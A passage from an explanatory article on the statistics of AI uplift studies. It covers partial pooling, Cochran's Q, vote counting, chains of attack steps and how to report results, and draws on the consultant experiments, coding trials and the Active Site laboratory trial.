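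The other half had to advise a company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers designed this task so that people would get the wrong answer from the spreadsheet unless they also paid attention to details in some interview notes.

| Group | Chose the right brand | Quality of argument (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and the course | 60% | 7.3 |

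Consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to choose the right brand, averaged across the two groups. The paper's abstract gives this as "19% less likely", but the relative fall is about 23%. MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?* correctly uses percentage points.

Chance is a poor explanation for these results. Each group had around 125 people, and the fall for those who took the course was more than four standard errors from zero. Changing the scale would not remove the difference either, because the effects on the two tasks have opposite signs.

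The direction of the effect also depends on what the researchers measured. Graders who didn't know the right answer found arguments by consultants with GPT-4 more coherent and persuasive, even when the recommendation was wrong. If the researchers had scored only the quality of the argument, they would have reported a gain on the task where AI did the most harm.

The course also had opposite effects on the two tasks. It slightly improved marks on the shoe task, but people who took it did worse on the brand task than people who had GPT-4 alone, though not quite significantly (p = 0.08). Teaching people to use a model can therefore widen the differences between tasks, perhaps because it encourages them to trust the model where they shouldn't.

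Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested the tasks beforehand and chose some that GPT-4 could do and some that it couldn't. Their experiment therefore shows that a model can improve people's performance on one task and worsen it on another that seems about as hard, but it can't show how often this happens. The model also dates from April 2023, and newer ones may not make the same mistakes.

### Data science and software

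*Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports a trial in which other consultants at the same firm tried data science problems chosen because ChatGPT could not solve them by itself. Few of these consultants knew how to code. The treatment arm received 20 minutes of training in using ChatGPT, and the control arm received 20 minutes of training in using public resources such as Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. Training both arms made the comparison fairer than training only the treatment arm would have.

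Consultants with ChatGPT scored higher on all three tasks, by 49 points on coding, 20 on statistics and 17 on prediction. Those with some coding experience matched professional data scientists on coding and statistics but fell well short on prediction. The researchers could score only the 487 people who submitted work, so the results could be biased if having ChatGPT affected who submitted.

Afterwards, all the consultants answered technical questions without ChatGPT, and Wiles and colleagues found no evidence that the treatment group did better. A suite that included those questions would have shown a mixed result, with gains on three tasks and none on a fourth. The null result would mean that people had not learned much from the model. That would do little to reassure a risk assessor, because someone who still has the model doesn't need to have learned anything from it.

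Comparisons between separate trials are harder to interpret. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes three trials of AI coding tools. In one, programmers did a single small task 55.8% faster. In another, 4,867 developers at three companies were 26% more productive on average. In the third, experienced developers working on their own projects were 19% slower. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026) reviews much of the same evidence and concludes that the effect depends on people's expertise, the novelty of the task and the maturity of the code. That may well be right, but the three trials can't show which factor made the difference, because they differed in all of them at once, as well as in the tools and outcomes. The developers who were slower also believed that the tools had made them faster, so asking people which tasks a model helps them with is unlikely to settle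 the question.

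## Estimating all the tasks together

In the example suite, 40 people attempted task H and 280 attempted the other seven tasks. When an analyst estimates how much the AI model helps with task H, how much those 280 people should count depends on the statistical model.

| Model | Assumption | Estimated gain on task A | Estimated gain on task H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each task alone | Nothing about how the tasks are related | 40 | −5 |
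| Common effect | The true gain is the same on every task | 20 | 20 |
| Partial pooling | True gains differ but cluster around an average | 21.5 | 18.2 |

Partial pooling, also called hierarchical, multilevel or random-effects modelling, uses the data to set how much weight each task's own result gets. Here its estimates are close to the common effect because the eight results vary only slightly more than they would by chance alone.

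### The average gain

The eight estimates average 20 points. Different people did each task, so the standard error of the average is 15/√8, or 5.3 points. The average is 3.8 standard errors from zero (p = 0.0002), with a 95% interval from 9.6 to 30.4 points. Together, the tasks provide strong evidence of uplift, even though no single task is significant in a two-sided test after correction.

The average gives stronger evidence here than the count test or the sign test because it uses the size of every estimate. It is also less sensitive to one person's result. If one more person in the control arm had completed task C, the average gain would have fallen only to 19.4 points.

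Even if the model helps much more with some tasks than others, 20 points is a fair estimate of the average gain over these eight. The common-effect assumption, that the gain is the same on every task, matters only to someone who reads 20 points as the gain on each task.

Independence matters more. Suppose the same 40 people had done all eight tasks, and the estimates had a correlation of 0.3. The standard error of the average would then be

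15 × √[(1 + 7 × 0.3)/8] ≈ 9.3 points.

The interval would run from 1.7 to 38.3 points (p = 0.03). Eight tasks would provide as much information about the average as 2.6 independent ones.

### How much the tasks differ

The usual test for real differences between tasks is Cochran's Q. The analyst squares each estimate's distance from the average, divides by the squared standard error, and adds up the results. For the example suite, Q = 1,700/225 = 7.6. If the true gain were the same on every task, Q would average 7, the number of tasks minus one (the degrees of freedom). The p-value is 0.37, so the test gives no real evidence that the true gain differs between tasks.

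Two other figures come from the same calculation.

- I² is the estimated share of the variation that reflects real differences instead of chance. It equals (Q − 7)/Q, or about 7%.
- τ (the Greek letter tau) is the estimated standard deviation of the true gains. The variance of the eight estimates is 243, and sampling error accounts for 225 of it. The remaining 18 is τ², so τ is about 4 points.

With eight tasks and 20 people per arm, Q has little power to detect differences in uplift between tasks, as the table shows for an average gain of 20 points. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that the model helps about equally with everything.

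| True standard deviation between tasks (points) | Range of most true gains (points) | Chance that Q is significant |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 to 30 | 8% |
| 10 | 0 to 40 | 20% |
| 15 | −9 to 49 | 43% |
| 20 | −19 to 59 | 65% |
| 25 | −29 to 69 | 81% |

A model could greatly improve people's performance on one task and slightly harm it on another, and the Q test would still probably not detect the difference. The 95% interval for τ in the example suite runs from 0 to 28 points, so the estimate of 4 is very imprecise. If the true standard deviation were 15 points, the researchers would need about 80 people per arm, or about 26 tasks of the current size, to have a good chance of detecting it.

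I² is easy to misread for the same reason. It is a share of the total variation, so it depends on how noisy the study is. With 80 people per arm, the same τ of 4 points would give an I² of 24%.

If the same people did all eight tasks, errors shared across tasks would cancel in comparisons between tasks. The same eight numbers would then give stronger evidence that the model helps more with some tasks than others, but weaker evidence that it helps on average. With a correlation of 0.3 between the errors, Q rises to 10.8 (p = 0.15) and τ to about 9 points.

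### How partial pooling works

The model has two levels. Each task has a true gain θ (theta), which comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. Each estimate y then comes from a normal distribution centred on that task's true gain, with a spread of one standard error:

θ ~ Normal(μ, τ²), y ~ Normal(θ, SE²).

The best estimate of a task's true gain lies between its own result and the average:

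estimate = μ + B × (y − μ), where B = τ²/(τ² + SE²).

B is the fraction of a task's distance from the average that remains in its estimate. Here it is 18/(18 + 225), or about 0.07. Task A's result is 20 points above the average, and 1.5 of those points remain, so its estimate falls from 40 to 21.5. Task H's result is 25 points below the average, and 1.8 of those points remain, so its estimate rises from −5 to 18.2. Statisticians call this shrinkage. Estimates shrink less for tasks with more participants. With 80 people per arm, 24% of a task's distance from the average would remain.

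Shrinkage counteracts the inflated estimates that small studies produce. The highest and lowest of eight noisy results are probably too extreme. Pulling them towards the average makes the estimates more accurate overall, provided that the statistical model describes the tasks reasonably well.

With τ fixed at its estimate, the 95% interval runs from 9 to 34 points for task A and from 5 to 31 for task H. All eight intervals exclude zero, so eight tasks now seem significant instead of three. But the conclusion for task H comes almost entirely from people who did other tasks, and reporting that the study found a gain on task H without saying so would be misleading.

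### How much depends on τ

The amount of shrinkage depends on τ, and eight tasks are too few to estimate τ precisely. The next table repeats the calculation for values of τ compatible with the data.

| τ (points) | Estimate for task A | Estimate for task H | Chance that A's true gain exceeds 30 points | Chance that H's true gain exceeds 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 3% | 83% |
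| 4 | 21.5 | 18.2 | 10% | 69% |
| 10 | 26.2 | 12.3 | 34% | 39% |
| 15 | 30 | 7.5 | 50% | 25% |
| 28 | 35.5 | 0.6 | 66% | 14% |

In the example, the smallest uplift of concern is 15 points. Whether task H's uplift probably exceeds that depends on the value of τ, so we can't tell from the results of task H's participants alone.

A Bayesian analysis deals with this by averaging over possible values of τ, weighted by how well each fits the data and by a prior (how plausible each value was beforehand). If every value was equally plausible, the estimates are about 26 points for task A and 12 for task H. A prior that favours small differences, with most of its weight below 10 points, gives about 22 and 18. The simpler calculation, which uses only the single best estimate of τ, gives results close to 22 and 18 but ignores the uncertainty about τ. Both priors are defensible, and with so few tasks,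 analysts should report results under more than one.

### Eight schools

The best-known use of partial pooling closely resembles the example suite. In 1981 the statistician Donald Rubin analysed eight randomised experiments, each in a different high school, on coaching for the SAT, an American university admissions test. *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009) reprints the results next to the pooled estimates.

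| School | Estimated gain (SAT points) | Standard error | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 15 | 11 |
| B | 8 | 10 | 7 |
| C | −3 | 16 | 6 |
| D | 7 | 11 | 7 |
| E | −1 | 9 | 5 |
| F | 1 | 11 | 6 |
| G | 18 | 10 | 10 |
| H | 12 | 18 | 8 |

School A seems to have gained 28 points and school C seems to have lost 3, but their pooled estimates are gains of 11 and 6. The schools differ by less than chance would normally produce (Q is 4.7 on 7 degrees of freedom), so the best single estimate of τ is zero. With that value, every school would have the same estimated gain of about 8 points. The Bayesian estimates of 11 and 6 still differ because they take into account that τ may be larger.

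Gelman and colleagues then simulated 1,000 such studies in which the true effects had a standard deviation of 5 points, and compared every pair of schools. When they analysed each school alone, 47% of the studies had at least one significant difference between schools, and only 63% of the significant differences were in the right direction. With partial pooling, 5% of the studies had at least one, and 89% of those differences were in the right direction. When they raised the standard deviation to 10 points, 86% of the significant differences were in the right direction with separate analyses, and 96% with partial pooling.

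They argue from this that multilevel models usually make corrections for multiple comparisons unnecessary. A correction widens the interval without changing the estimate. In the example suite, Bonferroni leaves task A at 40 points with an interval from −1 to 81. Partial pooling moves the estimate to 21.5 and narrows the interval. Pooling also makes it harder to claim that tasks differ. The gap between tasks A and H is 2.1 standard errors when the tasks are analyzed separately (p = 0.03), and 0.6 after pooling (p = 0.57).

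Pooling can also make effects clearer. Gelman and colleagues reanalysed a programme for premature babies that ran at eight sites. In an analysis by birth weight, four of the Bonferroni intervals included zero, but none of the multilevel intervals came close to zero.

They argue partly from the view that true effects in social science are hardly ever exactly zero, though they accept that effects of zero make sense in genetics. Uplift research may be somewhere in between, since a model that has no useful information about a task may add almost nothing to what people can do. The effects in a suite with several such tasks and a few large gains would not fit a bell curve around one average.

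### Predicting a new task

A risk assessor often cares about a task that is not in the suite, because researchers can't test every task that an attacker might need to do. The interval for the true gain on a new task has to allow for uncertainty about the average and for variation between tasks:

μ ± t × √(τ² + SE²),

where SE is now the standard error of the average and t is about 2.45 for eight tasks. This gives a range from 3 to 37 points, compared with 10 to 30 for the average alone. If τ were 15 points instead of 4, the range would be −21 to 61. The narrower prediction is therefore only as good as the estimate of τ.

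The prediction is also valid only if the new task is the same kind of task as the old ones. We can't use eight written tests to predict results for laboratory work, however precise their average is.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes a related distinction in a February 2026 report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. As the trade publication Executive Gov explains, the report separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across a wider population of similar questions. NIST says the two need different estimation methods, and that evaluators often don't make clear which one they mean.

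An average uplift has the same ambiguity. The average of 20 points has a standard error of 5.3 if it describes only these eight tasks, whatever τ is. If it estimates the average over all the tasks that the researchers might have chosen, its standard error is 5.5 when τ is 4 points and 7.5 when τ is 15.

Keller and colleagues recommend considering generalized linear mixed models, which are regressions with terms for effects that vary from question to question. These regressions can estimate accuracy, the difficulty of each question, and how much of the variation comes from each source. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, had already urged people who test language models to report statistical uncertainty, using an example of two models compared on three benchmarks. Both works cover tests of models alone, so an uplift study needs an additional term for the people taking part.

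### The pooled analysis of the Active Site trial

Hong and colleagues used a model of this kind to combine the five tasks in their laboratory trial. In outline, it is

log odds of success = task difficulty + person's skill + (average effect + task's own deviation) × access to models.

The last term applies only to people in the treatment arm. The deviations come from a shared distribution, so the model partially pools the effect across tasks.

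| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% interval | Probability that models help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, observed | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 | not calculated |
| Core sequence, pooled model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 | 78% |
| A new task of the same kind | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 | 86% |

The intervals in the last two rows are credible intervals, which have a 95% probability of containing the true value if the model and its priors are right.

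Pooling reversed the direction of the result for the core sequence. The observed ratio is based on only nine completions, while the pooled model also used the results on individual tasks, which mostly favoured the treatment arm.

A much simpler calculation gives a similar answer. Combining the five odds ratios, with more weight on the more precise ones, gives a common odds ratio of 1.40. The interval is 0.97 to 2.03 if the task results are independent, and about 0.8 to 2.4 if they have a correlation of 0.3. The wider interval is more realistic because the same people did all five tasks. The heterogeneity statistic Q is 2.3 on 4 degrees of freedom, so the odds ratios varied less than they usually would by chance alone. The trial therefore gives no evidence that models helped more with cell culture than with cloning, though with only five tasks it could easily have missed such a difference.

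The choice of scale affects the combined estimate more than the choice of software. Combining risk ratios instead gives about 1.1, because the pipetting task gets nearly two-thirds of the weight and its high success rate keeps its risk ratio close to 1.

Hong and colleagues fitted the pooled models after the trial to make up for the low completion rates. They compared four versions, with and without a term for each person's skill, and with and without pooling across tasks. They used cross-validation to choose between them, which estimates how well a model predicts each result from all the others. Higher scores (closer to zero) are better.

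| Model | Cross-validation score |
|---|---|
| Skill term, pooling across tasks | −309.0 |
| Skill term, tasks separate | −310.8 |
| No skill term, pooling across tasks | −362.7 |
| No skill term, tasks separate | −364.9 |

The skill term made a large difference, but pooling raised the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome by only about 0.2% on average, over the 765 results from 153 people on five tasks. This is a weak reason to prefer pooling. Reassuringly, all four versions gave broadly similar overall estimates, though their estimates for individual tasks differed more.

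Hong and colleagues conclude that the average uplift on a task is probably modest, with an upper bound that excludes effects above 2.6 times. That is a reasonable summary of these five tasks with models from mid-2025. It is less secure as a limit on a new task, because five tasks provide little information about how widely effects vary, so the estimate of that variation depends largely on the priors. The researchers describe their priors as weakly informative and have published their code, so others can check how much the priors affect the results.

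Zhang and colleagues used a related statistical model to compare how people in the two arms wrote, such as how long their answers were and how much confidence they expressed. The model included terms for the person, the question and, where possible, how much AI access changed each person's results. A study can separate that last term from ordinary differences in skill only if the same people work both with and without AI. Zhang and colleagues' plan also listed simpler statistical models to use if the full one failed to fit, which is common when few people take part.

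### Using partial progress

A small trial can also give more information if the analysis uses how far each person got, rather than only whether they succeeded. Hong and colleagues did this for four of the tasks with an ordinal regression, which estimates the odds that a person gets beyond a given step. It assumes that access to models multiplies those odds by the same amount at every step.

The researchers fitted each task separately, so pooling did not affect the estimated probabilities that models helped (81% to 96%). However, these four estimates are not independent confirmations.

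The regression assumes an equal effect at every step, which is doubtful for cloning. People with models were ahead at each earlier step, and 29% of them reached the milestone near the end, compared with 24% of the control arm, but slightly fewer finished. A single odds ratio combines this early advantage with a possible disadvantage at the end, though the difference at the end could be chance. If only a finished product is dangerous, the early steps matter less than their number in the regression suggests. They matter more if a real attacker would have longer than eight weeks or get help with the last step.

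### Do the tasks belong in one model?

Partial pooling treats the tasks as exchangeable. The gains may differ, but before seeing the results, the analyst has no reason to expect a larger gain on one task than on another.

The assumption is easier to defend for the eight schools, which all coached for the same test, than for a suite that mixes written questions, coding and laboratory work. Gelman and colleagues warn that combining different outcomes takes "a bigger methodological and conceptual jump". They also point out that ordinary corrections for multiple comparisons treat all the tests alike, so those corrections have the same problem as multilevel models.

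They solve this by building what the analyst already knows into the statistical model. Suppose the researchers had noted in advance that tasks A to D were written and E to H were practical, and expected AI to help more with the written ones. The statistical model would then pull each task towards the average of its own group, which is 32.5 points for the written tasks and 7.5 for the practical ones. Here the results within each group vary less than expected by chance, so the estimate for task A would be 32.5 points instead of 21.5, and the estimate for task H would be 7.5 instead of 18.2.

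Analysts have to group the tasks before they see the results. An analyst who sorts the tasks by result and then finds a reason to separate the top four from the bottom four will always find a gap. With standard errors of 15 points, that gap would average 22 points even if the true gains were all equal, which is close to the 25-point gap in the example.

Pooling can also hide one dangerous task. Suppose the true gain is 10 points on seven tasks and 60 on the eighth, and every estimate equals the true gain.

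1. The average of the eight estimates is 16 points.
2. Q is 9.7 (p = 0.2), so the test for differences finds nothing.
3. The estimate of τ is 9 points, so each task keeps 28% of its distance from the average.
4. The pooled estimate for the eighth task is 28.5 points, with an interval from 11 to 46.

Estimating the dangerous task together with the seven harmless ones cuts its estimated gain by more than half, and the interval excludes the true gain of 60. Analysed alone, the dangerous task would have a p-value of 0.00006 and would remain significant after any of the usual corrections.

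Assuming a normal distribution causes much of this, because it makes one extreme task among seven similar ones very improbable. A distribution with heavier tails allows for an occasional outlier and shrinks it less, though eight tasks are too few to show which distribution is right. A simpler safeguard is to report each task's own estimate next to the pooled one. If uplift on one task would be especially dangerous, the researchers should name that task before the study, recruit enough people to test it by itself, and leave it out of the pool.

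## Summarising a suite: averages, counts, extremes and chains of steps

People who read about an uplift study often remember one figure for the whole suite. For the example suite, that figure could be any of the first four in this table.

| Summary | Example suite | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain | 20 points | How much does the model help across these tasks? |
| Count of significant tasks | 3 of 8 | On how many tasks did the gain pass a significance test? |
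| Largest gain | 40 points (task A) | Does the model help a lot with anything? |
| Smallest gain | −5 points (task H) | Is there anything it doesn't help with? |
| Success on the whole sequence | not measured | How many more people would complete every task? |

The last row has no figure because different people did each task, so nobody attempted all eight.

### The average depends on the weights

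The average of 20 points weights all eight tasks equally. If experts thought task A mattered as much as the other seven together, it would carry half the weight, and the average would be 29 points (95% interval 13 to 44). If task H carried half the weight instead, the average would be 9 points (−6 to 25). Researchers who chose the weights after seeing the results could therefore report either a clear gain or no significant gain.

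Analysts who combine studies often weight each result by its precision, which is one divided by the squared standard error. This makes no difference in the example suite, where the standard errors are all equal. In real suites measured in percentage points, it gives more weight to tasks that almost everyone fails or almost everyone passes, because success rates vary least on those tasks. Suppose a model raises success from 50% to 70% on one task and leaves it at 5% on another, with 20 people per arm on each. The simple average gain is 10 points, but the precision-weighted average is about 3, because the hard task gets almost five times the weight.

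An average can also hide gains and losses that cancel out. A model that adds 30 points on one task and takes away 30 on another has an average effect of zero, but someone who knew which task was which could use the model only where it helps. People can't always tell where that is. The consultants in the experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues did worse on the brand task with GPT-4, even though they were free to ignore its advice.

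### Why more tasks can make a count worse

Vote counting means sorting results by statistical significance and taking the most common category as the conclusion. Hedges and Olkin analysed the practice in *Vote counting methods in research synthesis* (1980). In a talk on meta-analysis, Viechtbauer (2016) credits their later work with showing that when studies have low power, vote counting becomes less likely to find a real effect as the number of studies grows.

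In the example suite, if the true gain is 20 points on every task, each test has 27% power. As researchers add tasks, the share of significant results settles at around 27%, even though the model helps with every task. Adding tasks therefore makes it less likely that most results will be significant, but more likely that a test of the average gain will detect the improvement.

| Tasks in the suite | Chance that most are significant | Chance that the average gain is significant |
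|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 27% |
| 8 | 4% | 96% |
| 20 | 0.7% | over 99.9% |
| 40 | 0.05% | over 99.9% |

The problem goes away when power is above 50%. With 95 people per arm and 80% power, most of the eight tasks would be significant in 94% of studies. But few readers know the power of the tests behind a count, and "3 of 8" doesn't show whether each task had 20 people per arm or 200.

Vote counting can also exaggerate an effect. *Why vote-counting is bad* describes two very small studies, with 50 participants between them, that found large effects, and one study with 550 participants that found an effect close to zero. The vote is still two to one for an effect. The same could happen in an uplift suite if researchers tested a few people on each of several written tasks and many people on one practical task.

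A count is still useful when a report gives only the direction or significance of each result, because there is nothing better to combine. It also suits a narrow question, such as how many tasks qualify for a follow-up study.

### The largest and smallest gains

The largest gain matters most when one task is enough to cause harm, or when that task is the only thing stopping people. But the largest of several estimates is usually too high. If the model added exactly 20 points to each of the eight tasks, the largest estimate would average 41 points and the smallest −1, so the example suite's 40 and −5 are unremarkable. With 20 tasks, the largest would average 48 points, even though the model would be no more helpful.

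Readers can get a more reliable range for the largest true gain in two steps.

1. The largest true gain can't be smaller than the average true gain. The one-sided 95% lower limit for the average is 11 points, so the largest true gain is probably at least that.
2. For the upper limit, take the highest of the eight one-sided 95% upper limits, which is task A's, at 65 points.

The upper limit needs no correction for multiple comparisons. To claim that every gain is below 65 points, researchers must rule out a larger gain on all eight tasks, and that requirement already makes a false claim unlikely. The same reasoning puts the smallest true gain between −30 and 29 points. These ranges are much less impressive than "up to 40 points on some tasks and nothing on others", but the data don't support narrower ranges without further assumptions.

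Whether the smallest gain shows that a model is harmless depends on how the steps of an attack combine. People often argue that it does, because if an attacker has to complete every step, help with the easy ones doesn't matter unless the model also helps with the hardest.

### A chain of three steps

Suppose a project has three steps, and a person who fails any of them fails the project. The model helps with the first two steps but not with the third, which almost nobody can do.

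| Step | Control | Treatment | Gain (points) | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 80% | 20 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 50% | 70% | 20 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 5% | 5% | 0 | 1.00 |
| All three | 1.5% | 2.8% | 1.3 | 1.87 |

If passing one step doesn't make a person more or less likely to pass another, the success rates multiply:

control: 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 1.5%

treatment: 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.05 = 2.8%

The average gain is 13 percentage points and the smallest is zero, but neither figure matches the gain over the whole chain. Out of 1,000 people, 28 would finish with the model and 15 without it. The model nearly doubles the chance of finishing, but adds only 1.3 percentage points.

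The risk ratios also multiply (1.33 × 1.40 × 1.00 = 1.87), which makes ratios more convenient than percentage points for a chain. A step on which the model makes no difference has a ratio of 1 and leaves the overall ratio unchanged. It does reduce the gain in percentage points, because most of the extra people who get through the first two steps then fail the third.

"The weakest step" can mean the step with the lowest success rate or the step with the smallest gain. Here both are step 3, but they can differ, because a model could help most with the hardest step. Raising success on step 3 by only 5 points, from 5% to 10%, would double the share of people with the model who finish, from 2.8% to 5.6%. Even if everyone with the model passed step 1, only 3.5% would finish.

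### When the weakest step decides

The next table varies the assumptions about how people get through the chain. In every row, one person making one attempt at each step has the success rates given above, except that in the second row nobody passes step 3. A study that tested each step separately would therefore report an average gain of 13 points in all eight cases.

| Situation | Control | Treatment | Gain (points) | Risk ratio |
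|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps independent, one attempt each | 1.5% | 2.8% | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Nobody can pass step 3 | 0% | 0% | 0 | undefined |
| People who can pass step 3 usually pass the others | 4.1% | 4.5% | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| People who can pass step 3 always pass the others | 5% | 5% | 0 | 1.0 |
| 20 attempts at step 3 | 19% | 36% | 17 | 1.9 |
| 10 attempts at every step | 40% | 40% | 0.04 | 1.0 |
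| Someone buys in step 3 | 30% | 56% | 26 | 1.9 |
| A teammate does step 1 | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0 | 1.4 |

The argument from the weakest step works if nobody can pass that step. But this requires evidence that the true pass rate is zero or close to it, which a score of zero in a small study can't provide. If the true rate were 5%, all 40 participants would still fail in 13% of studies with 20 people per arm.

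The argument also works if the people who can pass the hardest step need little help with the others. In the third row, those people pass each of the earlier steps 90% of the time without the model and 95% of the time with it. The model mostly helps people who will fail later anyway, so it has little effect on the chance of finishing.

Otherwise the argument usually fails. If people can keep trying step 3, or pay someone else to do it, it is no longer much of an obstacle, and the help with steps 1 and 2 adds far more percentage points. In the row where someone buys in step 3, the same model adds 26 points instead of 1.3.

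Repeated attempts can also make uplift disappear. With ten attempts at every step, almost everyone gets through steps 1 and 2 with or without the model, so the outcome depends on step 3. The model might still save people time. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, participants could attempt each task as often as they liked, and those who mastered pipetting needed a median of five attempts with models and eight without. The final success rates, 82% and 78%, differed much less.

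These rows assume that each attempt is independent. If 5% of people understand step 3 and the other 95% never will, twenty attempts are no better than one. A single success rate doesn't show which case applies, so researchers need to record how many times each person tried and whether later attempts went better.

### Real steps are correlated

The summary of the trial by Active Site describes success on the whole core sequence as the product of the success rates on the three tasks. That would be correct if the tasks were independent, but the results suggest they were far from independent.

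| | Control | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Completed cell culture | 42 of 76 | 53 of 77 |
| Completed cloning | 14 of 76 | 12 of 77 |
| Completed virus production | 9 of 76 | 14 of 77 |
| Expected to complete all three, if independent | 1.2% (about 1 person) | 2.0% (1 or 2 people) |
| Actually completed all three | 6.6% (5 people) | 5.2% (4 people) |

Some of the correlation arose because the rules required participants to grow cells successfully before trying to produce the virus. But if everyone who produced the virus is treated as having passed cell culture, the expected rates rise only to about 2% and 3%. Differences in skill and persistence probably explain much of the remaining correlation.

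Multiplying the task results would have suggested that models raised the chance of completing the sequence by about 60%, but actual completions slightly favoured the control arm. Among people who produced the virus, 5 of 9 in the control arm completed the sequence, compared with 4 of 14 in the treatment arm. These numbers are too small to conclude that the models helped people who were unlikely to finish the sequence, but they show that an arm can lead on two of three tasks and still trail on the sequence.

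Hong and colleagues allowed for some correlation between tasks when they planned the trial. If they had treated the tasks as independent, they would have expected completion rates of 13% without models and 31% with them, instead of 18.8% and 40.4%.

Researchers can avoid assuming independence by measuring the success rate at each step only among participants who passed the earlier steps. These rates always multiply to the correct total. But after step 1, the comparison between arms is no longer fully randomised. If the model helps weaker participants pass step 1, the treatment arm will enter step 2 with more of them than the control arm, and the model may look less useful on step 2 than it is.

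### One end-to-end endpoint or several smaller ones

Instead of multiplying the success rates of individual steps, a trial can have people attempt the whole sequence and count how many finish. This is closer to the threat because the count already reflects every correlation between steps, so nobody has to estimate them. Active Site says it made the core sequence the main outcome because failing at any one of the three tasks would mean failing to make a virus.

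However, very few people finish the whole chain. In the three-step example, reaching 80% power would take about 80 people per arm for step 1, 90 for step 2 and 1,950 for the whole chain. With 100 people per arm, there is a 22% chance that nobody in the control arm would finish.

Multiplying the results of separate steps makes better use of a small sample, but the estimate is still imprecise. If 100 people per arm attempted every step, whether or not they had passed the earlier ones, the 95% interval for the overall risk ratio would run from roughly 0.5 to 6.5. Counting only people who passed all three would give roughly 0.3 to 13. Nearly all the uncertainty in the narrower interval comes from step 3, which has about five successes in each arm, so most of the extra effort in such a study should go into the hardest step.

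Even the core sequence in the Active Site trial was not an end-to-end test. Hong and colleagues point out that participants completed the procedures separately, not as one workflow. The researchers supplied the materials for virus production, so nobody had to rely on what they had made in the cloning task. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would be steps in a real chain, so we can't tell from it whether models help with them.

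Another approach is to ask experts how likely a plan is to work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports an Amazon study in which people without expertise wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with and without a model. Experts rated each stage for accuracy, completeness and chance of success, and estimated the probability that the whole plan would deliver a weapon and cause mass casualties. Every plan gets an end-to-end score, so the study doesn't depend on a few successes.

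Nobody carries out the plans, so the scores are only as good as the experts' judgement. An expert may also rate a clearly written plan too highly, as graders did with the consultants' arguments. The study confirmed material uplift in one of the four domains, the radiological one. This result is another count, so readers need the estimated gains and intervals for the other three domains before concluding that the model didn't help there.

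### Partial progress

Measuring how far people get is a compromise between testing single tasks and counting only those who finish everything, and it gives researchers more successes to compare. In the Active Site trial, 8 people with models and 5 without completed RNA quantification, while 14 with models and 7 without reached the milestone before it. The risk ratio was 1.97 for the milestone (interval 0.87 to 4.55) and 1.58 for the finished task (0.57 to 4.43). Neither result was significant, but the milestone result was less uncertain.

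Readers can easily overrate a treatment arm's lead across many steps, because the number of steps depends partly on how finely someone divided the work. Hong and colleagues found the treatment arm ahead on 21 of 22 steps, while Active Site's summary of the same trial reports 16 of 17.

Suppose 80% of people reach the first step of a task and 40% reach the last, and the model makes no difference. If there are three steps, reached by 80%, 60% and 40%, the treatment arm will be ahead at all three in about 27% of large studies, compared with a 12.5% chance of getting three heads in three coin tosses. The figure is higher because an arm that is ahead at an early step tends to stay ahead at later ones. If researchers divide the same task into 22 steps, the treatment arm will still be ahead at every step in more than 13% of studies, while the chance of 22 heads in a row is 1 in 4 million.

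The 22 steps in the Active Site trial belonged to four tasks, so the lead on 21 steps is more like four related observations than 22 separate ones. As with benchmark questions, researchers can avoid this problem by giving each person one overall score, provided they fix the scoring rule in advance.

Researchers also have to decide how to weight each step. If all steps count equally, starting a task adds as much to the score as finishing it. This makes sense for studying how people learn, but not for estimating how many people could do harm.

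### What a study should publish

No single summary suits every reader, so a study should publish enough data for readers to calculate their own. The list below draws on reporting standards for medical trials and on recent guidance for uplift studies.

| What to publish | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|
| The number of people assigned to each arm and the number who succeeded, for every task | Calculate any measure of uplift and check the tests |
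| An interval for every task, including the null results | See which gains the study rules out |
| One primary endpoint, fixed before data collection | Tell a planned result from one picked afterwards |
| Every outcome tested, planned or not | Judge how much selection there could have been |
| One pooled estimate, with the variation between tasks | See the overall gain and how far tasks may depart from it |
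| How the tasks relate to the threat | Decide whether to average the tasks, multiply them or look at one alone |

Medicine already has rules for much of this. Hong and colleagues state that their trial meets the 2025 CONSORT guidelines, and they based their analysis plan on E9(R1), a 2019 addendum on estimands to international guidance on drug trials. An estimand is an exact definition of the quantity a trial aims to estimate, including how to treat people who drop out or break the rules. In the Active Site trial, the primary estimand was the difference between the arms in the share of people who completed the core sequence, counting everyone in the arm they were assigned to. Without such a definition, two analysts could calculate different gains from the same data and both claim to have followed the plan.

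*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) asks that system cards, the reports developers publish about their models, include scores for people alone, AI alone and people with AI, along with uplift ratios and confidence intervals. The score for AI alone is useful because it can show that people are failing to use the model's capabilities. But a ratio needs the success rates next to it, since a ratio of 1.9 could mean a rise from 1.5% to 2.8% or from 30% to 56%.

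*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* covers most of the list. It asks for a single primary outcome, or a composite whose weights researchers justify and preregister. It recommends reporting τ² (the variance of the effects) and the correlations needed to combine studies. It also asks researchers to set out before collecting data how they expect the model to change the outcome and what could go wrong along the way. The guidelines are new, and their authors acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

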